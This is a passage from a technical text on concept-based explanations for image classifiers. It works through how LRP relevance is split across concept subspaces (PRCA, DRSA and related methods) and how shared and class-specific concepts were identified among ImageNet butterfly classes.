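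To find the relevance of a concept, one first runs LRP down to the restored activations, which gives each a′_j a relevance R_j. Each a′_j is a sum of contributions from the concepts:

a′_j = Σ_k h_kᵀ(U_k)_j

Here (U_k)_j is row j of the block U_k. The LRP-0 rule divides R_j in proportion to these contributions:

R_k = Σ_j (h_kᵀ(U_k)_j / a′_j) × R_j

Now let c_j = R_j / a′_j. This is the relevance per unit of activation, and the list of these values is the context vector c, which describes how strongly the output responds to each entry of the activation vector. Since h_k does not depend on j, it can move outside the sum. The rest, Σ_j (U_k)_j c_j, is U_kᵀc. This gives

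R_k = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀc)

If an activation is zero, c_j is set to zero. This is safe because standard LRP rules assign no relevance to inactive units.

The formula multiplies the part of the activation that lies in the concept's subspace by the network's response in the same subspace. A concept can be strongly present and still have no relevance if the output does not respond to it. If the activation part and the response point in opposite directions, the relevance is negative. In a convolutional layer, the same matrix applies at every position, and summing the relevance over positions gives R_k for the whole image.

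Suppose a layer has two channels with a = (2, 1) and c = (3, −1), so the channels have relevance scores of 6 and −1. Concept 1 has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and concept 2 the direction (0.8, −0.6). The activation of concept 1 is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the response to it is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, so its relevance is 2 × 1 = 2. The activation of concept 2 is 1 and the response to it is 3, so its relevance is 3. The concept relevances sum to 5, the same total as the channel relevances.

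This agreement is not a coincidence. Summing the formula over all concepts gives aᵀUUᵀc, and because UUᵀ changes nothing, this equals aᵀc, the total relevance of the channels. LRP can then continue from each concept to the original channels and on to the pixels. At the channels, the division looks like this:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Concept 2 | 4.8 | −1.8 | 3 |
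| Both | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The simpler methods are special cases. If U is the identity matrix, each concept is one channel, R_k is a_k c_k, and the procedure is CRP. At the last layer of a network that averages over positions, c consists of the class weights divided by the number of positions. If the concepts are also at right angles, the formula gives the last-layer scores of Vielhaben and colleagues, averaged over the image. If the concepts are not at right angles, Uᵀ no longer reverses U, so they need a different virtual layer. Any invertible matrix followed by its inverse also restores the activations.

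Chormai and colleagues applied the virtual layer to the "basketball" class of a VGG16, using four subspaces of a middle layer. The resulting heatmaps showed evidence from the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

### When the heatmaps add up

With LRP, the fraction of relevance that a unit passes to each input depends only on the activations and weights, so splitting the relevance by concept does not change that fraction. The concept heatmaps therefore add up to the ordinary heatmap at every pixel if both use the same rules, even when biases or an ε absorb some of the relevance. Gradient × Input has the same property in networks made of ReLU layers and other piecewise linear functions.

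This makes a program easy to test. If the heatmaps for all concepts and the remainder do not add up to the LRP heatmap, apart from rounding, the code contains an error.

With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, an exact second step would have to repeat the whole first step for every changed version of the image. With 50 points along the path in each step, Integrated Gradients would need 2,500 evaluations per concept. Chormai and colleagues' practical version computes the context vector once, for the original image, and treats it as constant in the second step, so only the activations still depend on the pixels.

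The practical version can change the scores of individual pixels while leaving their total the same. Suppose one concept covers the whole layer, and the logit is the square of its activation. On the path from the black image to the photograph, pixel 1 first raises the activation from 0 to 1, and pixel 2 then raises it from 1 to 2. The logit goes from 0 to 1 to 4, so ordinary Integrated Gradients gives the pixels scores of 1 and 3. The practical version uses the average response, 2 logit points per unit of activation. Each pixel adds one unit, so each gets a score of 2.

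| Method | Entry c_j of the context vector | Do the concept heatmaps add up to the ordinary one? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | Relevance divided by activation | Yes, at every pixel |
| Gradient × Input | Gradient of the logit | Yes, at every pixel, if the network is piecewise linear |
| Integrated Gradients, practical version | Average gradient between zero activation and the actual activation | Usually only in total |
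| Shapley values, practical version | Shapley value of the channel divided by its summed activation | Usually only in total |

The grand total in the last two rows equals the logit only if the network outputs zero both for zero activations and for the baseline image. For Shapley values, even R_k is an approximation. Chormai and colleagues first compute a Shapley value for each whole channel, then divide it among the concepts with the LRP rule.

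### The cost of K heatmaps

An explanation with K concepts needs K heatmaps instead of one. With LRP, one forward pass and one backward pass to the chosen layer give the relevance scores R_k for all concepts. Each concept then needs its own backward pass from that layer to the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues report that computing heatmaps for the most relevant concepts takes about as long as a backward pass, and that computing a complete atlas takes seconds.

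The number of heatmaps a person will look at is usually a tighter limit than computing time. A late layer of a VGG16 has 512 channels, and nobody will look at 512 heatmaps for one photograph. Achtibat and colleagues rank the channels by relevance and show the top few. One extra pass that keeps all the other channels at once can produce a single remainder heatmap for them. Without this heatmap, the viewer cannot tell whether the displayed concepts account for most of the logit or only a small part of it.

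The practical version of Integrated Gradients takes more computation with each added concept, because each concept needs its own gradients along the path. Eight concepts and 50 points on the path require 400 backward passes. The practical version of Shapley values needs many masked images, but the same images can be used for every concept, since only the activations in each one matter. It is still so slow that Chormai and colleagues averaged their tests of it over only ten validation images per class.

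### Multiplying a heatmap by a concept mask

Not every method that draws concept heatmaps divides up an ordinary one. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, multiply a relevance map by a mask that shows where a concept is present. Their concepts have names such as "yellow beak", and each corresponds to a vector v_k of channel weights. For a new image, the method weights the channels by this vector, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and scales the result to between 0 and 1. This gives the mask M_k(p). The concept's map is then

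M_k(p) × Σ_i max(0, v_ki) × R_i(p)

where R_i(p) is the LRP relevance of channel i at position p.

The values in these maps need not add up to the total relevance. Suppose all 4 points of relevance at a position come from one channel, and the vectors for white dots and orange bands both give that channel a weight of 1. If the masks are 0.9 for the dots and 0.8 for the bands, the two maps show 3.6 and 3.2, which add up to 6.8 instead of 4. If neither mask covers the position, the 4 points appear in neither map. A viewer therefore cannot use these maps to work out how much of the logit came from each concept.

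To measure how much a concept matters overall, ConEx blanks out the region where the concept's mask exceeds its mean and records the relative fall in the class probability. The final explanation adds up the concept maps, weighted by these falls. Unlike R_k, these weights come from an intervention. However, blanking out a region removes everything in it, so white dots and orange bands, which occupy much of the same wing, could both receive credit for the same fall.

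Elisha and colleagues report that ConEx outperforms earlier methods on several tests, including some that alter image regions according to the map. These alteration tests measure whether a map ranks the regions correctly, which it can do even if its values don't sum to any particular total. ConEx may therefore be a good way to find and name evidence, but it does not separate overlapping concepts in the sense of the joint scores R_pk. Its heatmaps are also available only for convolutional networks so far.

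### Placing the concepts outside the model

DictXAI, from Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, does produce scores that add up, but its concepts are not part of the network. They form a dictionary of image patterns, called atoms. An atom can be a Gabor filter, for example, which is a small striped patch with a fixed position, angle and width. The method writes the image x as a weighted sum of atoms d_j and a remainder d_0:

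x = d_0 + Σ_j α_j d_j

The method chooses the weights α_j that minimise ½|d_0|² + λ Σ_j |α_j|. The first term keeps the remainder d_0 small, and the second keeps most weights at zero, so only a few atoms are used. The remainder contains everything the atoms miss, so adding it to the weighted atoms gives the original image and leaves the classifier's output unchanged. The dictionary thus works much like a virtual layer before the network's first layer.

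The attribution step can use several methods. Occlusion subtracts one atom from the image and measures how far the output falls. LRP first computes the ordinary heatmap and then divides each pixel's relevance among the atoms in proportion to their share of the pixel's value:

R_j = Σ_p (α_j d_jp / x_p) × R_p

Suppose a pixel has a value of 10 and a relevance of 4. If two atoms supply 6 and 3 of its value and the remainder supplies 1, the three parts receive 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 of the relevance.

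In this formula, the classifier affects the result only through the ordinary heatmap R_p. Two classifiers with the same heatmap for an image therefore get the same atom scores, so the basic LRP version of DictXAI cannot distinguish model A from model B. Occlusion can reveal such differences because it runs the classifier again on the altered image.

Keeping the concepts outside the network has other advantages. The same atoms work for any classifier, so one can compare networks with completely different layers. The meaning of an atom is also clear from the start, whereas people have to work out what a channel responds to. But the dictionary has to suit the images. On handwritten digits, Schnake and colleagues obtained a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.017 with 800 atoms learned from the data, and 0.032 with about 10,000 Gabor filters.

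Atoms are also tied to a place in the image, so a white dot on the left wing and one on the right wing are different atoms, whereas a single channel can respond to both. A concept such as "animal on branch" would be even harder to express, because animals and branches can appear in many different arrangements of pixels. DictXAI is therefore better suited to edges, textures and recurring artefacts than to the abstract concepts in a network's later layers.

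## Choosing the concepts to separate

The virtual layer accepts any set of directions at right angles to each other, even random ones. The concept heatmaps will still add up to the ordinary heatmap, so checking the sum cannot show whether the concepts were chosen badly. Chormai and colleagues measured how much relevance random directions carry in a 512-channel middle layer of VGG16. On average over 50 ImageNet classes, the whole layer had a relevance of 11.47 and a single random direction had 0.02, about 1/512 of the total. Displaying eight such directions would leave almost all the relevance in the remainder.

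Methods for finding better concepts differ in what they look for and in what they need besides the network:

| Method | What it looks for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single channels | Nothing: each channel is a concept | Example images for labelling |
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Directions that detect named objects and parts | Images with outlined and named objects |
| Non-negative factorisation | A few patterns that rebuild the activations | Images that the network assigns to the class |
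| Sparse autoencoder | Many patterns that rebuild the activations, with few active at once | A large set of images |
| Sparse subspace clustering | Groups of activation vectors that share a subspace | Images of one or more classes |
| Language-anchored decomposition | Patterns that match a list of names and rebuild the activations | A language model and a model that compares images with text |
| Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) | The directions with the highest average relevance | Images and their context vectors |
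| Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) | Several subspaces, each highly relevant in some places | Images and their context vectors |

### Single channels

Using the channels as they are takes no training, and the concepts are the same for every class. But one pattern often involves many channels. In the VGG16 layer above, the best single channel for a class had an average relevance of 0.97, less than a tenth of the layer's total. A viewer would need a long list of channels to see where most of the evidence came from. A channel can also respond to several unrelated patterns, and then no single label fits it.

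Grouping the channels by name shortens the list. Chormai and colleagues used Network Dissection for comparison. This method takes the strongest 0.5 per cent of each channel's responses and names the channel after the labelled object, part, texture or colour that they overlap most. It found 114 different concepts in this layer, but only 51 passed its threshold for overlap, so more than half of the names rested on weak matches.

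### Directions learned from labelled concepts

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues started with named concepts and looked for a direction to match each one. They used about 30,000 images in which people had outlined 660 kinds of objects and object parts. For each kind, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the activation vector at one position whether that object or part was there. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, gave the direction q_c of concept c.

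They then rebuilt the weight vector w of each class from these directions:

w = Σ_c s_c q_c + r

A program adds one concept at a time, always the one that leaves the smallest remainder r, and keeps every amount s_c positive. In the last layer, the heatmap of a concept is s_c q_cᵀa(p), where a(p) is the activation vector at position p, and r gives one more heatmap for everything the named concepts do not cover. The researchers allowed only positive amounts because people find negated concepts hard to understand. If a network treats the absence of a sofa as evidence for "airport", that evidence ends up in the remainder because the method cannot express it.

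For a photograph that a network classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21 per cent of the score, "palm" 8 per cent, "tail" 7 per cent and "sheep" 5 per cent. The remainder contributed 46 per cent. This was a fairly good result, since the remainder averaged 65.9 per cent for a ResNet50 trained to recognise scenes. A larger dictionary might not eliminate the remainder because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a network may rely on patterns that people have no word for.

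A limited dictionary can also produce misleading labels. In one explanation of a VGG16, "airplane" contributed to the prediction "crosswalk", and in another "sofa" contributed to "market". The researchers took this as evidence that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. But the fit can use only the 660 directions in its dictionary, so "airplane" may instead have been the closest one to some unnamed pattern on the road. The percentages alone don't show which interpretation is correct.

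### Non-negative factorisation

Labels are unnecessary if the concepts are whatever patterns recur in the activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), collect the images that the network assigns to a class, cut them into crops and run each crop through the network. They average the activations of each crop over all positions, which gives one activation vector per crop. These vectors form the rows of a matrix A, which they approximate by a product of two smaller matrices:

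A ≈ H Wᵀ

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of H lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Neither matrix may have negative entries, so concepts can only add to each other. This tends to produce concepts that correspond to parts. For the class "chain saw", the researchers obtained six concepts and labelled them engine, blade, human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunk.

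The best-known example from CRAFT is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as "shovel". The two most influential concepts in CRAFT's explanation were "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training. The researchers chose these labels after looking at the image crops, so "ski pants" could also stand for something more general, such as thick, pale fabric.

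The case also shows why the choice of images for the matrix matters. Fel and colleagues select them by the network's prediction rather than the correct label. A set of only correctly classified shovels could leave out the patterns behind the network's mistakes.

Non-negative factorisation requires activations that are never negative. ReLU guarantees this, but activations in NFNet, the network in the butterfly example, can have either sign. The solution is also not unique. Suppose two crops have the activation vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild both vectors exactly, but so do the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). A person would probably give the two pairs of directions different labels.

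CRAFT's importance scores also differ from the concept relevance R_k. CRAFT multiplies the amounts in H by random factors between 0 and 1 and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept. This measure, the total Sobol index, is never negative, so it does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. CRAFT's heatmaps show which pixels caused the network to detect a concept, not how much those pixels added to the logit through that concept.

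The directions can still be used to compute relevance. If an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions plus an error, the LRP-0 rule gives concept k

R_k = h_k Σ_j W_jk c_j

where h_k is the amount of the concept, W_jk is entry j of its direction, and c_j is entry j of the context vector. The error receives the rest of the relevance and becomes the remainder.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but from a much larger stock of concepts. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which often has many more units than the layer under study has channels. The encoder computes the amounts h = ReLU(Va + b), and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give Wh + d. Training minimises

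|a − Wh − d|² + λ Σ_k h_k

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation vector. The second keeps most amounts at zero, so only a few concepts explain each position. The concept directions need not be at right angles, and their entries can be negative. The formula for R_k above applies here too, with the error and the constant d in the remainder.

The drawback is a list of perhaps thousands of concepts, which someone has to rank by R_k and label one by one from the top. If the penalty λ is too large, the error grows and more of the relevance ends up in the remainder, while a λ that is too small leaves many concepts active at every position and makes the explanation hard to read.

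Factorisation and autoencoders share a more basic weakness. Both are optimised to rebuild activations rather than to explain the logit. If grass covers half of every photograph in a class, it will get its own concept even if it barely affects the logit. A small red stripe that decides the classification may be lost in the reconstruction error. FACE, a 2025 variant of CRAFT, addresses this by adding a penalty when the rebuilt activations lead to different predictions from the original ones.

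### Sparse subspace clustering

Some concepts take more than one direction to describe. A car window may look different in sunlight and in shade, and a method that allows only single directions could split it into two concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore look for subspaces of any dimension. Their method, multi-dimensional concept discovery, has three steps:

1. Take activation vectors from many positions and write each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Vectors from the same subspace tend to use each other.
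2. Group the vectors that use each other into clusters.
3. Find the main directions of each cluster with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions in which data vary most. These directions span the concept's subspace, and an estimate of the cluster's dimension decides how many to keep.

The clusters depend only on the activations, but the researchers use the class weights w to check how much the resulting concepts cover. They split w into a part that lies in the directions of the concepts and a part w⊥ at right angles to all of them. The completeness score is

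η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

In the three-channel example from the last-layer method, the class weights are (2, −1, −1). The white dots and orange bands together cover channels 1 and 2, so w⊥ is (0, 0, −1) and η is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. With the white dots alone, η would be about 0.67.

Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until η reaches a target. For the police van the target was 0.5, which left half of the squared length of the weight vector in the remainder. The score η contains no activations, so it describes the class as a whole. A direction with a small weight can still matter in a photograph that activates it strongly, so each explanation also needs the remainder's own score.

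### Starting from a list of names

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) combines factorisation with names, without using outlined objects. A language model proposes 25 short descriptions for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. A program removes vague descriptions, near-duplicates and those that contain the class name. It then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to find where each description applies. The program draws a small red circle at one place in the image, uses CLIP to score the marked image against the description, and repeats this for every place, typically 49 in total.

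These scores replace H in the factorisation and stay fixed while the method learns only the directions W that best rebuild the network's activations. Each direction thus has a name from the start. For a new image, the method estimates the amounts from the activations and W, without using CLIP again.

The names make explanations easier to compare. The concept "maple neck" marked the neck of an electric guitar in several photographs, while the leading factor of FACE marked a different part each time. But the names may be wrong. If ears and whiskers usually appear at the same place in the coarse grid, their CLIP scores will be similar, and the fit will have little information to separate their directions. Akash and colleagues show that the amounts change considerably once the network's activations determine them. This suggests that the result does not merely copy CLIP, but it doesn't show that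 a direction still matches its name after the change.

They also tested whether the names help find directions that the classifier depends on. When they let the method learn the amounts instead of fixing them, its score in a test that deletes the leading concepts fell from 0.902 to 0.507. But CRAFT reached 0.808 in the same test without names, so names can't be the only way to find such directions.

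The percentage given with each named concept is that concept's share of the rebuilt activations. It does not measure relevance, because its formula contains neither the class weights nor the logit. "Crowd in the background" could have a large percentage because crowds fill the photograph, even if the class score hardly responds to them. Applying the formula for R_k to the same directions would give relevance.

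### The most relevant direction

PRCA searches for the directions that carry the most relevance. Chormai and colleagues derived it from a form of PCA that finds the directions with the largest activations. On NFNet-F0, however, the top PCA direction counted against the class on average, with a relevance of −2.22, compared with 6.57 for the whole layer.

PRCA takes the context vector c into account as well. For a single direction u of length 1, the general formula for R_k becomes (uᵀa)(uᵀc), the activation along u times the response along u. This can also be written as

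R = ½ uᵀ(acᵀ + caᵀ)u

PRCA finds the u that maximizes the average of R over many activation vectors. This u is the top eigenvector of the matrix E[acᵀ + caᵀ], where E is the average. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The average relevance of the direction is half its eigenvalue. For d directions, PRCA uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Standard software computes them in one step, without random starting points. If the context vector always equals the activation vector, PRCA gives the same result as PCA.

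Suppose that a layer has two channels and there is only one activation vector, a = (3, 1), with the context vector c = (0, 2). The matrix acᵀ + caᵀ then has the rows (0, 6) and (6, 4), and its eigenvalues are 8.32 and −4.32. The table compares the two eigenvectors with the original channels:

| Direction | Activation | Response | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1: (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2: (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
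| PRCA direction: (0.58, 0.81) | 2.57 | 1.62 | 4.16 |
| Remainder: (0.81, −0.58) | 1.85 | −1.17 | −2.16 |

The total is 2 in both cases, but the PRCA direction alone has 4.16. It lies halfway between a and c, so both have a positive component along it. In the direction at right angles to it, the activation is positive and the response negative, which makes the relevance negative. For a single pair of vectors, the two scores are always

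½(aᵀc + |a||c|) and ½(aᵀc − |a||c|)

The remainder is zero only if a and c point in the same direction. Otherwise it is negative, and the PRCA direction has more relevance than the whole layer.

The same thing happened in real networks. In the VGG16 layer with a total relevance of 11.47, one PRCA direction averaged 13.63, so the remainder must average −2.16. The match with the example is a coincidence. Chormai and colleagues take such results as a sign that the activations contain inhibitory signals, which hide weaker evidence in an ordinary heatmap.

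Neither channel in the example had negative relevance, so the negative score came from the choice of directions. A negative PRCA remainder therefore does not prove that the network recognised a pattern and counted it against the class. One has to look at the remainder's heatmap to see whether it marks anything recognisable.

The remainder can be informative. Chormai and colleagues manipulated photographs of Tibetan terriers so that the heatmap resembled that of an unrelated image, while the photograph and the network's output barely changed. They then split the manipulated heatmaps with PRCA. Across 50 photographs, the part from the top direction was closer to the original heatmap than to the false one. In the examples they show, the positive part of the remainder resembled the false heatmap. When they used more PRCA directions, the false heatmap appeared in the PRCA part too. The experiment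 covers one class and one layer of a VGG16, so it does not show that PRCA is a general defence against manipulation.

PRCA isolates what is most relevant without separating the concepts within it. With two directions, it maximises their combined relevance, which stays the same when the pair rotates within the plane they span. If that plane contains the evidence from both a ball and a court, the objective is no higher when each has its own direction.

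### Several relevant subspaces

DRSA divides the layer into K subspaces at right angles to each other and adjusts all of them together. Let R⁺_kn be the relevance of subspace k for activation vector n, with negative values set to zero. DRSA combines these values in two steps. For each subspace, it computes a soft maximum over the activation vectors:

m_k = √(average over n of (R⁺_kn)²)

It then combines the K results with a soft minimum and searches for the subspaces that make this as large as possible:

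(average over k of √m_k)²

The soft maximum gives higher scores to subspaces that are highly relevant in a few places. Suppose one subspace has a relevance of 1 in each of four activation vectors, and another has 4 in one of them and 0 in the others. The plain average is 1 for both, but the soft maximum is 1 for the first subspace and 2 for the second. A subspace that responds strongly to the ball therefore scores higher than one that responds a little to both the ball and the court.

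The soft minimum keeps one subspace from capturing all the relevance. For two subspaces, soft maxima of 4 and 0 give ((2 + 0)/2)² = 1, while soft maxima of 2 and 2 give 2. DRSA therefore favors a division in which every subspace is relevant, so it may split a class with only one important concept into pieces of similar size.

There is no formula for the best subspaces, so a program has to approach them in small steps. Chormai and colleagues used this recipe for each class:

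1. Choose 500 training images of the class at random and take the activation vectors at 20 random positions in each. This gives 10,000 vectors.
2. Compute the context vector for each of them from the logit of the class, for instance with LRP. Rescale both sets of vectors, which makes the optimisation more stable.
3. Start with a random orthogonal matrix U and divide its columns into K blocks, one per subspace.
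4. Change U slightly in the direction that raises the objective, then restore the right angles by replacing U with U(UᵀU)^(−1/2). Repeat this 5,000 times.
5. Run the procedure from three random starting points and keep the result with the highest objective.
6. Sort the subspaces by their average relevance.

This took about ten minutes for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536, on a Quadro RTX 5000 graphics card. It only has to be done once per class, and the same U can then be used for every new photograph.

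In the "basketball" example, DRSA separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. It used four subspaces of 128 dimensions each from VGG16's layer Conv4_3, the last layer in the fourth of the network's five convolutional blocks. Together the subspaces fill the whole layer, so there is no remainder. The label names only the ball, and the other three concepts show how much the network relied on the setting of a game.

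The researchers chose the photographs in this example so that all four subspaces would be clearly visible. They drew 1,000 random sets of images and kept the set with the highest DRSA objective. In other images, such as a close-up of a ball on a white background, some of the four heatmaps might well be nearly empty.

Keeping concepts at right angles, as DRSA does, has a drawback. Related concepts, such as the parts of an animal, may well have similar directions, and nothing in training pushes a network to keep them at right angles. If the directions for a dog's ears and muzzle overlap, DRSA has to divide the common part between two subspaces or assign it to one of them. Vielhaben and colleagues tested two other methods with concepts at right angles on the last layer of a ResNet50, and both found only one relevant concept per class. That result may not apply to DRSA, because its soft minimum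 works against this outcome, while neither of the two methods tried to share the relevance among the concepts. One was PCA, and the other first picked the subspace that covered most of the class weights and left only what remained for the others.

### Which layer

Early layers represent simple patterns and late layers more complex ones. In Chormai and colleagues' VGG16, Network Dissection found 10 kinds of object in Conv4_3 and 31 in Conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, counting only matches above its threshold. The number of textures rose only from 22 to 24. Chormai and colleagues used the first stage of NFNet-F0 for the butterflies, where differences in colour and texture mattered most, and the second stage for their tests on 50 varied classes.

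A very late layer can merge concepts that a person would keep apart. The final step of a classifier has to separate the classes, and Fel and colleagues argue that the network gradually blends the different patterns of one class before that step. They split a confusing concept by taking the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and factorising the activations of those crops in an earlier layer.

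They tested the results by showing people five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and asking them to pick the odd one out. Non-experts succeeded 61 per cent of the time with the original concepts and 67 per cent with the split ones. Machine-learning experts improved from 70 to 75 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In another test, both groups judged that a crop fitted the split concept better than the original about three quarters of the time. Splitting seems to help, but the original concepts were already fairly coherent.

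The last layer needs only simple arithmetic, so it is a sensible place to start if the network allows it. Moving to an earlier layer makes sense if the concepts look mixed or the question is about colours and textures.

### How many concepts

No method gives a reliable rule for the number of concepts. Chormai and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces, and three layers, to check whether DRSA kept its advantage over a version without context vectors. It mostly did, but they do not recommend a number of subspaces. With Vielhaben and colleagues' completeness score, the user chooses a target score instead of a number of concepts, but a target of 0.5 is just as arbitrary as a choice of four subspaces.

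More concepts generally cover more of what the network uses. In the deletion test, Akash and colleagues' method scored 0.860 with 10 named concepts per class, 0.902 with 25, 0.953 with 50 and 0.956 with 100. The error in the rebuilt activations was a poor guide to this coverage, since it was slightly higher with 50 concepts than with 10.

It is safer to start with too many concepts than too few. Relevance scores are additive, so two DRSA subspaces can be merged by adding their heatmaps, without a new fit, but splitting a subspace requires a new search.

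### One class or several

Fitting each class separately means all the concepts in a fit describe that class, which is better for explaining a single kind of prediction. But the concepts of different classes are then not comparable. Subspace 3 for "monarch" is unrelated to subspace 3 for "admiral", and if both classes use white dots, each fit will produce its own version of them.

A joint fit gives all classes the same concepts, which made it possible to see that "monarch" and "admiral" share the white dots. Chormai and colleagues used 125 training images from each butterfly class for this fit. The classes should have similar numbers of images, or the largest will dominate. Their logits should also be on a similar scale, because DRSA squares the relevance scores, and a class with logits twice as high as the others could take up most of the subspaces. Dividing each class's context vectors by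 their average size would reduce this effect.

A joint fit also needs enough concepts to cover all the classes. With six classes and only four subspaces, some subspaces would have to combine patterns from different classes that have little in common.

### Signs of a wrong choice

A set of heatmaps and example images usually shows whether the concepts need to change:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
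|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: two concepts mark the same places and have similar example images | Too many concepts | Merge the two |
| Mixtures: the example images of one concept fall into unrelated groups | Too few concepts, or a layer that blends them | Add concepts, then try an earlier layer |
| Unreadable remainder: it has a large score but no visible pattern | The search missed relevant directions | Add concepts, or search by relevance |

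Duplicates are not always errors. Two subspaces at right angles can mark the same ball because one responds to its colour and the other to its outline. If an edit that removes only the colour, as described for the flicker, affects the two concepts differently, they should stay separate.

DRSA's subspaces together have to cover everything in the layer, so there is no separate remainder that a viewer could take as a warning. For the class "zebra", the researchers could describe three of the four subspaces as the body, the legs and the top part of the body, but the last only as "other features". A subspace like this is effectively a remainder and should be labeled as one.

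Repeating the fit with a different random start or a different sample of images is also worthwhile. The angles between the old and new subspaces, and the two runs' heatmaps for the same photographs, show how much the concepts have changed. If "faces" becomes a mixture of faces and outfits in the second run, the data do not determine that concept well enough to support a conclusion.

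## Telling class-specific concepts from shared ones

A classifier computes a logit for every class, so one can draw a heatmap for each class. In a photograph of a monarch, the white dots raise the logit for "monarch". They may also raise the logit for "admiral", because admirals have white dots too. Both heatmaps will then mark the dots, and comparing them won't explain why the logit for "monarch" is higher.

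### When two classes have the same heatmap

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an extreme example in which the heatmap of evidence that an animal in a photograph is a Siberian husky looks "essentially the same" as the heatmap of evidence that it is a transverse flute. Rudin, who argues for models that people can understand without a separate explanation, concludes that such maps show which part of the image the network uses but not what it does with that part. She also objects to the habit of showing a heatmap only for the correct class, because a method that drew the same map for every class would then look convincing even if the classifier were always wrong.

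Shared concepts are only one possible reason for the resemblance. Rudin notes that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whichever class is being explained. Many programs also scale each heatmap's colours to its own maximum, so a map for a logit of 6 and a map for a logit of 0.6 can look identical. Drawing both maps on one colour scale, with the logit next to each, removes that problem. Separate concept scores for each class are needed to find out whether the network uses the same concepts for both.

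Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020), in *MACE*, found the same problem in a photograph of a wolf. Several heatmap methods gave nearly the same picture for "wolf" and for "fox", the class with the second-highest probability. MACE learns ten concepts for each class and gives each a positive or negative score. For "fox", only the legs had a positive score. A viewer learns more from this than from the two heatmaps, but it doesn't show that the classes share the legs, because MACE learns each class's concepts separately. Legs for "fox" and legs for "wolf" would be two different concepts. The scores also come from extra layers trained to imitate the classifier, not from dividing up the classifier's own logit.

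### The butterfly study

A joint fit avoids the first of these problems because all classes get the same concepts. Chormai and colleagues made such a fit for six ImageNet butterfly classes: monarch, admiral, ringlet, cabbage, sulphur and lycaenid. They wanted to learn about the butterflies as well as the network, so they chose their most accurate classifier, NFNet-F0. It was right on 82 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 70 and 72 per cent for their two versions of VGG16. DRSA extracted eight subspaces, S1 to S8, from the 125 training images per class.

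The researchers then computed the relevance R_k of each subspace in the validation images, always for the logit of the butterfly actually shown. A subspace matches a class if

Q_0.75[R_k | class] > Q_0.85[R_k]

The left side is the 0.75-quantile within the class, the value that the top quarter of its images exceed. The right side is the 0.85-quantile for all six classes pooled, which the top 15 per cent of images exceed. A subspace therefore matches a class if more than a quarter of the class's images are in the top 15 per cent overall. Chormai and colleagues used quantiles because a concept often appears in only some images of a class. For example, a pattern on the upper side of a butterfly's wings is hidden when the wings are closed.

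The rule gave ten matches:

| Subspace | Matching classes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Ringlet, sulphur | Yellow surfaces |
| S4 | Monarch, admiral | White dots |
| S5 | Monarch | Orange and black wing texture |
| S7 | Admiral | Orange pattern on the wings |
| S8 | Ringlet | Dotted pattern on the wings |
| S2, S3, S6 | Cabbage | No label |

The last row follows from the counts. The researchers report three matches for cabbage, and only these three subspaces are left. That accounts for all ten matches, so lycaenid has none. Lycaenids are a large family that includes blues and coppers, so perhaps no single pattern appears in enough of the photographs. The network's evidence for "lycaenid" must still have passed through the eight subspaces, because they fill the layer, but it was never concentrated enough in one of them to meet the rule.

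In a scatter plot of the scores for S4, S5 and S7, monarch images score high on S4 and S5, admiral images score high on S4 and S7, and images of the other four classes lie near zero on all three. This supports labeling S4 as shared and S5 and S7 as class-specific. The white dots (S4) contribute strongly to the monarch and admiral classes and very little to the rest.

The study's example photographs show each class's concepts at their clearest. For each image in a class, the researchers found the lowest score among the class's matching subspaces, then chose the image where that score was highest. A monarch photograph with scores of 3 for dots and 3 for bands would be chosen over one with scores of 5 and 1. Most monarch photographs will show at least one of the two concepts less clearly.

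### What the quantile rule can miss

Under this rule, at most three of six equally sized classes can share a concept. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the top 15 per cent of the study's 300 images contained 45. A class needed at least 13 of those 45 to match, so four matches would have needed 52.

In general, a concept can match fewer than 60 per cent of the classes, so with two or three classes it can match only one. If the researchers had compared only monarchs and admirals, the white dots could not have come out as shared, however much the model relied on them to recognise both.

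Under this rule, a concept that is equally relevant to all six butterflies matches none of them, because its 0.75-quantile is the same in every class as in the pool, and the pooled 0.75-quantile can't be higher than the pooled 0.85-quantile. The outline of a pair of wings might be such a concept. A concept that contributes nothing to any class also has no matches, so anyone who finds a subspace without matches should check its average relevance before dismissing it.

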